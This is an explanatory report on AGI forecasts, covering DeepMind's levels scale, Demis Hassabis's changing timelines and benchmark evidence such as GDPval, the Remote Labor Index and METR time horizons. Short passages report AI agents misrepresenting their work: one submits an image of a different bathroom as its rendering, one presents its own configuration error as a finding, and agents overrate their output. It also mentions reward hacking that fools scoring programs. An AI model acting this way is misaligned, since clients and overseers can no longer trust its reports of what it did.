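# Competent AGI within five to ten years, and longer waits for the levels above it: the evidence for both forecasts

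## The levels of AGI and the source of the five-to-ten-year figure

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at a human level. Narrow AI, such as a chess program or a spam filter, does only one job. Researchers have never agreed on how well a system must perform, or on how many tasks, to count as AGI. Forecasts of AGI differ so widely partly because forecasters often have different systems in mind.

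In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels in place of a single threshold. Its second level, Competent AGI, comes closest to what most people have meant by AGI. Two forecasts now go with the scale. The arrival claim is that Competent AGI could come within five to ten years. The interval claim is that each later level will take longer to reach than the one before, because the work gets harder and the ethical demands grow. The two need separate treatment because evidence for one can count against the other. Rapid progress, for example, makes an early arrival more likely but is also a reason to doubt that the later levels will come slowly.

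### Performance and generality

The scale comes from *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The paper starts from nine existing definitions of AGI, including Turing's imitation game and the definition in OpenAI's charter. All nine involve breadth to some degree, but some leave out quality of performance. For example, two researchers had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI because they could address almost any subject. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct is general but not yet good enough.

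They therefore rate a system on two dimensions. Performance is how well it does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

| Level | Performance threshold | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | human crowd workers hired through a website |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini (2023 versions) |
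| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Competent AGI: none at the time of writing |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the grammar checker Grammarly | Expert AGI: none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | Exceptional AGI: none |
| 5: Superhuman | outperforms all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | artificial superintelligence (ASI): none |

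Level 4 bore the name "Virtuoso" in the first version, and the authors changed it later.

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so the standard depends on the task. A test of written English would compare the system only with people who are literate and fluent in English, a group that includes most English-speaking adults. In organic chemistry, the comparison is with the small group who have learned some, and the median member of that group is much harder to beat than the median adult.

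A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, even if it is far better on some and worse on others. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, and therefore rated them Level 1 overall.

"Levels of AGI" doesn't specify how many tasks count as "most". It suggests the share will be "a very high percentage", though probably less than 100, because individual people also do some tasks badly and we still call them generally intelligent. In ordinary English, however, "most" means more than half. By that definition, a system that matches the median skilled adult on 60% of cognitive tasks has reached Level 2, but it is far from Level 2 if "most" means a very high percentage. The choice of definition could change a forecast by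 years.

### What counts as reaching a level

Morris and colleagues do not require a system to perform physical tasks, partly because robotics lags behind, though they accept that a robot body would make a system more general. They consider metacognitive abilities prerequisites for generality. These include learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and correctly judging what other people know and want. The paper leaves open whether a system must demonstrate any particular one of these abilities to earn a given level. The levels depend only on what a system can do, so it does not have to be conscious or think like a human.

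The levels also measure what a system *can* do, whether or not anyone uses it. A laboratory that shows a system performing the required tasks has an AGI of that level, even if the system is never released. The paper excludes deployment because requiring it would bring in legal, social, ethical and safety obstacles unrelated to capability. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2, for example, as Expert for what it can draw but perhaps only Competent in the hands of ordinary users, who struggled to write good instructions.

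Half of the claim that higher levels will take longer to reach rests on ethics, but under this rule ethical demands can lengthen the wait for a level only if they slow down the building of the system. If a company finishes an Expert AGI and then spends three years deciding whether to release it, those three years don't count toward the wait.

Morris and colleagues grade how much autonomy people give a system separately from its capability, on a second scale from 0 to 5. At level 0, a person does everything without AI. At level 1, the AI is a tool for minor sub-tasks. At level 2, it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, and at level 3 it collaborates with a person as an equal. At level 4, the AI leads while the human guides it or does parts of the job, and at level 5 it is fully autonomous. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose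 a lower level, and a system limited in this way can still be an AGI. Morris and colleagues think equal collaboration is likely to work with Competent AGI, but full autonomy will probably have to wait for Exceptional AGI or ASI.

"Levels of AGI" describes a suitable test for its levels but does not supply one. The test would be a broad suite of tasks that people value in real life, including open-ended ones that need human judges, with new tasks added over time. Proving that a system falls short of a level would be much easier than proving that it has reached one, because it would take only some tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. The paper also leaves open whether the humans in the comparison may use AI tools. If they may, the bar for every level below the top, including Competent AGI, rises as AI improves.

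So two well-informed people can accept the same scale and still disagree about whether a given system is at Level 2. The same ambiguity affects any forecast of when Competent AGI will arrive.

### No dates in the scale

Morris and colleagues do not forecast when any level will arrive. The closest they come is to mention in their introduction that some researchers predict AI will broadly outperform humans "within about a decade", a prediction they do not adopt.

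"Levels of AGI" comments only briefly on the pace between levels. It says that progress from one level to the next "may be nonlinear", and that a system that acquires the ability to learn new skills may particularly speed up progress toward the next level. Nonlinear progress could also mean slowing progress, but the only mechanism the paper names makes it faster, and elsewhere the paper raises the concern that levels could follow one another too quickly for regulation and diplomacy to keep up. This is in tension with the claim that the levels above Competent AGI will take longer to reach. If learning to learn is part of what makes a system general, reaching Competent AGI may shorten the time to the later levels.

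### Hassabis's estimates, 2023 to 2026

The five-to-ten-year figure comes from Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind. He has also given several other figures. The right-hand column of the table below converts each into calendar years.

| When he spoke | Estimate | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | "just a few years, maybe within a decade" | by 2033 |
| January 2025 | three to five years | 2028–2030 |
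| March 2025 | five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026, interview | five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| January 2026, panel | 50% by the end of the decade | even odds by about 2030 |
| April 2026 | very likely within five years | by 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | 2028–2029 |

Hassabis made the first of these in a remark at a Wall Street Journal conference, which *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (Bove, 2023) reported the next day. Twenty months later he was more definite, telling the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that AGI was "probably three to five years away" (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, Kantrowitz, 2025).

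Hassabis then lengthened his estimate to five to ten years at a briefing in London on 17 March 2025, a date that comes from Asia Business Daily's *Hussabis, Google DeepMind CEO, "Human-level AI to emerge within 5-10 years"*. News outlets reported this as a forecast of AGI's arrival. The Decoder's headline, *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade*, is typical. But in the fuller quotation that ITPro printed, he made a weaker claim: he expected many of the missing capabilities to emerge over that period, and "we'll start moving towards what we call artificial general intelligence". He did not always hedge in this way. Perrigo (2025), in the TIME profile *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI’s Endgame*, has him predicting AGI in five to ten years without the qualification, and calls that rather pessimistic by industry standards.

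At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis gave two answers. On a panel, the moderator reminded him that a year earlier he had put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50%, and he replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. In an interview at the same meeting, published in full in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said five to ten years. The two answers are hard to reconcile if they refer to the same thing, but he may have been using a more demanding definition of AGI in the interview, which would explain the later date. The panel question was about "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit, while in the interview he added physical intelligence, the control that athletes have over their bodies, and said that robotics was still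 far off.

Reporters changed the figure further. *Google DeepMind CEO*, heise online's account of the same interview, says AGI will arrive in five to ten years "at the earliest", which turns the range into a lower limit.

Every estimate Hassabis has given since then has been for an earlier date than the interview figure. In April he said that AGI within five years was very likely and that computing power was the biggest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In May, at Stanford, he put it at 2030 plus or minus a year. The automatic transcript from McDowell (2026) prints the year as "20, 30", but Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* gives it correctly. That same month he told a reporter that he still broadly expected 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). In his essay that summer,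 *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away"; Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) covered the essay in mid-July.

Hassabis gave his latest figure, two to three years, in an October 2026 interview with the Wall Street Journal. *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Hunt calls the specific technical progress behind the change an open question, while 澎湃新闻 connects the change with advances at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis also runs. In May he had given the general reason that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, had begun to be useful in people's work and that several things he had thought further off were coming together.

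The estimate was first three to five years, then five to ten for most of a year, and then two to three. As of late 2026, the source of the five-to-ten-year figure no longer stands by it.

Hassabis sees unreleased systems and knows what his laboratory has tried without success, but he also runs a company that gains from the belief that AGI is near. There is some evidence that his estimates are not salesmanship. His 2025 timelines were longer than those of his main rivals, and he has objected to the use of AGI as "a marketing term for commercial gain". However, he told Axios in May that he had chosen some of his language, including the phrase "foothills of the singularity", to be a little provocative, so that governments and economists would feel more urgency. He was talking about his wording and not his dates, but the admission is still a reason to treat the dates as informed opinion and to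 look for evidence elsewhere.

### A higher bar than Level 2

Hassabis has consistently defined AGI, at its core, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. "And I mean all", he told Kantrowitz in 2026. He includes the capabilities of the most gifted people who ever lived. The system would have to come up with a deep mathematical conjecture, not just solve an open problem, or found a new genre of art as Picasso did. His favourite test is whether a system could arrive at general relativity from what Einstein knew at the time. Kanchwala calls this the Einstein Test in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

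Competent AGI only has to match the median skilled adult on most tasks, which is much less than Hassabis's definition requires. The median physicist, for example, has not founded a new theory of physics. A system that met Hassabis's definition would sit at Exceptional or higher on the DeepMind scale. He reserves the word "superintelligence" for abilities that no human brain could have, such as thinking in fourteen dimensions, and in March 2025 he called it still theoretical.

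OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Morris and colleagues place that at Exceptional AGI too. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares the DeepMind scale with a psychometric definition, which asks for the versatility of a well-educated adult, and one by the researcher François Chollet, which is based on how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar skills. Aguilera Briones argues that the three definitions measure different quantities rather than giving different estimates of the same one. The paper also examines the argument that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many tasks, and finds that it succeeds only if AGI is defined by task performance. One person chose and scored all the definitions, so the paper's tally deserves little weight, but the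 differences are visible in the definitions themselves.

The mismatch supports the forecast that Competent AGI will arrive within five to ten years. A system that can do everything the best humans can do can also do most things as well as the median skilled adult, so on Hassabis's own view Competent AGI should come no later than his date for AGI, and quite possibly sooner.

### What each claim asserts

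None of the statements above, by Morris and colleagues or by Hassabis, combines the forecast of Competent AGI within five to ten years with the forecast of longer waits for the levels above it. The person who first combined them is unidentified, so readers have no author's definitions to consult and have to interpret the combined forecast from its wording.

The claim that Competent AGI could arrive within five to ten years asserts very little if "could" is taken literally. Someone who gives Competent AGI a 10% chance over the next ten years can truthfully make the claim, and so can someone who gives it 90%. A more useful version puts the chance at 50%, as Hassabis did for his own definition of AGI in an estimate he stood by at Davos. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, *p*, then the chance that AGI arrives within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For this to equal 50%, *p* must be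 about 6.7% if the period is ten years and about 13%, roughly twice as high, if it is five.

People often use "the date of AGI" to mean the median, the average or the single most likely arrival date, so a forecast of one year is unclear unless the forecaster specifies which is meant. If the yearly chance stays at 6.7%, AGI is as likely as not to arrive within ten years, which is the median. The average wait is about fifteen years, because a long tail of late arrivals pulls it up. The single most likely year is the next one, because AGI can arrive in a later year only if it hasn't arrived in any year before. A constant yearly chance is a simplification. If one or two breakthroughs are still missing, as Hassabis believed in January 2026, the chance starts low and rises, and the most likely year moves further out.

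The interval claim, which is not qualified by "could", is that each gap between levels will be longer than the one before. According to Morris and colleagues, some systems had reached Level 1, Emerging AGI, by September 2023. If Competent AGI arrives in 2031, eight years later, the claim implies that Expert AGI cannot come before 2039, Exceptional AGI before 2047, or ASI before 2055. If Competent AGI arrives in 2028, those limits become 2033, 2038 and 2043.

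Hassabis's latest estimate does not fit this pattern. If his AGI is at least Exceptional and arrives by the end of 2029, AI must move up three levels in a little over six years from September 2023. For each step to take longer than the last, the first must have taken about two years at most, so Competent AGI must have arrived by the end of 2025.

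## How present systems measure up to the Competent level

A forecast of Competent AGI within five to ten years is cautious if the systems of late 2026 are almost at Level 2, and bold if they are far below it. Nobody has built the broad suite of tasks that Morris and colleagues described, so the evidence comes from narrower tests. Some adapt psychological tests for people, while others set AI systems hard mathematics or the kind of work that people do for pay.

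### The AGI Score

The AGI Score is the nearest thing to a single number for general ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists based on more than a century of test results. Many of the tests for these abilities are easy for people. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that earns all 100 is an AGI.

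| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
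| Long-term memory storage | keeping new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities. GPT-5 scored zero only on long-term memory storage, which includes remembering particular events and applying a person's corrections later without a reminder. A new employee who is told once how the office formats its invoices will usually remember it the next week. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 overall, with 19 of those points coming from reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and none from long-term memory or speed.

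The score is hard to convert into a level. Level 2 compares a system with adults who have the skill in question, but Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out specialised, economically valuable know-how. A system could score all 100 points and still be worse at accounting than the median accountant. Each ability is also capped at 10 points, and GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so later progress in mathematics cannot raise the total. The paper scores no model later than GPT-5, and its 57% figure is over a year old.

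### DeepMind's cognitive framework

DeepMind published its own measurement plan in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Morris co-wrote, also divides cognition into ten faculties, though the list is somewhat different. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic faculties.

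Under the plan, testers first give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, ideally private ones it cannot have seen in training. A large sample of people then does the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to tools. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles. Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the human median on even one faculty to struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each.

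That second profile looks much like Level 2, but it compares systems with a different group of people. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The difference matters little for everyday skills, but in organic chemistry a system could outperform half of this sample and still fall short of Level 2.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the plan with three hypothetical systems and give no scores for real ones. They say existing tests are not good enough and leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better tests are public, so models may have trained on the answers. DeepMind is working with academics on private replacements.

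### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

Present systems are furthest above the Competent level (Level 2) in mathematics, where they have passed it on any reading of the scale. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part of the set, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that the model had solved 97.6% of a revised version. The median person with mathematical training could solve very few of these problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had also helped to solve mathematical problems that had long been open.

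GPT-6 Astra also did well on a test of learning. In ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, a system enters small game-like environments without instructions and must discover the rules by acting. Astra scored 99.9%. On 96% of the levels it was more efficient than the foundation's human baseline, according to a statement by the foundation's Greg Kamradt, published by OpenAI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model had grasped how an environment worked, it generally needed about as many actions as a person. ARC Prize staff had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even in environments that it eventually solved.

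MindStudio, a software company, notes on its blog that the foundation does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence. MindStudio also objects to OpenAI's comparison with earlier models, because Astra ran with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models ran under less favourable conditions. This difference makes the improvement between models look larger than it was, but it barely affects the comparison with people, who also remember their reasoning between steps.

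Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 narrows the weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues found. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games as efficiently as a person, so it can learn within a session. But GPT-5 scored zero on retaining what it had learned once a session ended, and ARC-AGI-3 does not measure that.

### Tests of paid work

OpenAI built GDPval to test AI on the work people do in their jobs. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). Graders compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of tasks on which the AI wins or ties. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 13.7% (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*). By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%.

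Because ties count in the AI's favour, a system exactly as good as the professionals would score 50% or a little more. GPT-5.2 scored above that, and the models of 2026 have scored higher still. But OpenAI has made 220 of the tasks public, and developers may have tuned their models to them. Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, extended the benchmark with tasks it has kept private.

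| Model | Developer | Original GDPval tasks | Mercor's extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Every model scored at least 13 points lower on the private tasks, and four of the five dropped by more than 22. Harder tasks could explain a general fall, but they explain less well why Fable 5 rose from last place to first. That change would be expected if the other models had gained more from familiarity with the public tasks. Still, if Mercor scores its tasks as OpenAI does, all five models match or beat the professional more often than not.

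The Remote Labor Index gives a much lower figure. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists 240 projects that freelancers completed through the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web development. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. For each project, three human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

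When the index launched in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Some of that rise came from better resources. The original agents had a budget of $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second AI to criticise its drafts. Morris and colleagues rate what a system can do, so the test with better resources is the fairer measure. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so 15.8% probably understates what the best systems could do by December.

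A Competent system could score below 100% on this index. If a second freelancer, exactly as good as the first, redid every project, the evaluators would sometimes prefer the first one's work. The second freelancer should succeed on at least half the projects, since ties count as successes. Scale Labs filtered the projects for professional quality, so the originals may be better than a median freelancer's work, which would lower the Level 2 threshold somewhat, but 15.8% is still far below it.

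GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give different results mainly because they sample different work. Much of GDPval consists of documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Many of the index's freelance projects require design software, and the AI has to produce sets of drawings, videos or 3D models that are consistent with one another. Both benchmarks also leave out too much to show how a system compares with the median teacher or manager. The index excludes projects that involve dealing directly with a client, such as tutoring and customer service, and OpenAI has acknowledged that GDPval needs more industries and more interactive work.

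Scores also depend on who grades the work. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had calibrated on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In one project, the client wanted a bathroom redesign with a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a different bathroom. A judge can catch this mismatch only by opening the 3D file, and current AI is weak at operating 3D software.

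Mantell and Stewart (2026) recount in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would still have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer models had not met the employee standard either.

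Epoch's assessment is stricter than a Level 2 test would be. Its employees are specialists at a selective research group and are probably well above the median of people who can make a chart or plan a study. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Removing tasks that AI can already do makes sense for tracking progress, but it makes AI look less capable.

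### Where the weaknesses lie

In these results, the same system is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, a profile researchers often call "jagged". Models also differ in their strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but 164 on its index of software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Combining the best scores from different models would therefore be a mistake, unless somebody actually builds a system that passes each task to the right model. Burnell and colleagues would accept such a system, since they evaluate a system together with its built-in tools.

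Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that call for judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style to work from when it designed a graphic, but its chart was cluttered with too much information.

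In software, AI has enough trouble with long tasks that researchers measure progress by the length of task a model can complete. But on the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer for humans. Models still could not do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, yet they finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would have taken a person hours. AI also does fairly well on long tasks in other office jobs. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour assignments in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on them.

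Reliability is a bigger problem. ORGWorld, a benchmark released in December 2026, tests AI agents in simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. If one day's result does not affect the next, an agent with Fable 5.2's success rate would complete all five days of a working week about 16% of the time (0.696⁵). Scores for ordinary computer use are similar. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate programs through the screen, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

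The evidence on lasting memory is thinner than one would expect for an ability so often described as the main one missing from present systems. Burnell and colleagues found few good tests for several faculties, including learning. The clearest measurement is GPT-5's score of zero in October 2025, and the gap may have narrowed since then without anyone measuring it well.

### Why an average can mislead

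When a system's abilities are uneven, its rating can depend on how the results are combined. For example, a hypothetical system might have the following percentiles among skilled adults, with each ability assumed to account for a tenth of all cognitive tasks.

| Ability | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99 |
| Coding | 99 |
| General knowledge | 98 |
| Writing | 95 |
| Reasoning | 90 |
| Social understanding | 45 |
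| Visual design | 40 |
| Learning on the job | 30 |
| Checking its own work | 20 |
| Lasting memory | 5 |

The system's average percentile across the ten abilities is 62.1, but it reaches the median on only five of them. Level 2 requires at least the 50th percentile on most tasks, so the system does not qualify.

If the system's developers then raised its social understanding from the 45th to the 50th percentile, its average would rise only from 62.1 to 62.6, but it would reach the median on 60% of tasks and so qualify for Level 2 in the ordinary sense of "most". If "most" means 90%, it would still need to reach the median in visual design, learning on the job and checking its own work. Further gains in mathematics would not help it qualify under either meaning. A system at the 55th percentile on every task would have a lower average but would qualify under both.

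Giving each ability a tenth of the tasks overstates how well the made-up system would do, because real tasks usually need several abilities at once. A bookkeeper with perfect arithmetic who forgets every client's instructions will get much more than a tenth of the work wrong. This is why Burnell and colleagues think a serious weakness in one faculty will probably prevent a system from doing some things most people can do.

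### Has AI reached Level 2?

Some people at the leading companies think that AGI has arrived. Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said so when the company released GPT-6 Astra. He has a commercial interest and was not applying the DeepMind scale, but there is a reasonable argument for Level 2 that doesn't rely on him. The median skilled adult is a modest standard, since half of skilled adults fall below it. AI is far above it in mathematics, and very probably in general knowledge and coding. On GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, the leading models match or beat professionals more often than not, even on private tasks. Some of the tests that AI fails compare it with people who are better than the median.

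However, the freelance results, which cover 23 fields, are too low to be explained by the choice of comparison group. The tests also leave out most work that involves dealing with other people, so AI's level at such work is unknown. Morris and colleagues consider metacognition a prerequisite for generality, and present systems are still poor at judging their own work. GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a discovery, and the Center for AI Safety added a second AI as critic because its agents tended to overrate their own work. If "most" means a very high percentage of tasks, as Morris and colleagues suggest, these failures keep current systems below Level 2.

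No existing test can settle the disagreement, partly because the result depends heavily on who chooses the tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier in September. Two months later, in *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) published a benchmark of difficult work in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. The best model scored 12%. They had designed the benchmark to be hard for the best AI and intentionally left out fields such as government and insurance, so the score does not mean that AI is worse than the median chip designer or lawyer. The tests also use different comparison groups, and none uses the median adult with the relevant skill. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, Burnell and colleagues use people with a high-school education, and the work tests use particular professionals.

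The best systems have probably reached Level 2 if "most" means more than half of the cognitive tasks that a person can do at a computer from clear instructions. They probably have not if "most" means nine in ten and the tasks include loosely defined and interactive work. By the first definition, Competent AGI has probably already arrived, well ahead of the forecast. By the second, its arrival depends on how quickly the weak areas improve, and at least one of them has been improving fast. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in less than a year, though it would still have to roughly triple to reach the 50% that an equally good freelancer could expect.

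## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

How soon AI's weak areas catch up depends on the speed of progress, which is hard to measure with ordinary benchmarks. Models often go from very low scores to nearly full marks within a year or two, after which the test can't measure further improvement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures how long a task can get, in a skilled person's working time, before a model fails too often. This length, called the model's time horizon, has no maximum. The time horizons of the best models have doubled at fairly regular intervals since 2019, so it is possible to calculate when AI will complete tasks that take a person a month or a year if the trend continues.

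### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first collects tasks and times people on them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person 3 seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

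The people timed are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.

The AI then attempts the same tasks on its own, six times each, and a program scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model tricks the scoring program instead of doing the task.

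Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If *p* is the model's chance of completing a task and *t* is the task's length for a person, the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80%, the odds are four to one and the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. That ratio implies a β of about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 45%.

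When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The 50% is an average across tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, and AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

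### From one hour to 27

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set to 228 tasks, and the Opus 4.6 row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The last row comes from METR's 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). That row is based on new, harder tasks whose answers can still be checked.

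| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
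| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours | – |

The latest figure, 27 hours, is about three and a half eight-hour days, though some press accounts, such as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), describe it as about a working week.

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, but it has grown faster recently. METR found a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The choice of tasks affects these numbers. On the original 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, and GPT-5's horizon was 36% shorter than on the enlarged set. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

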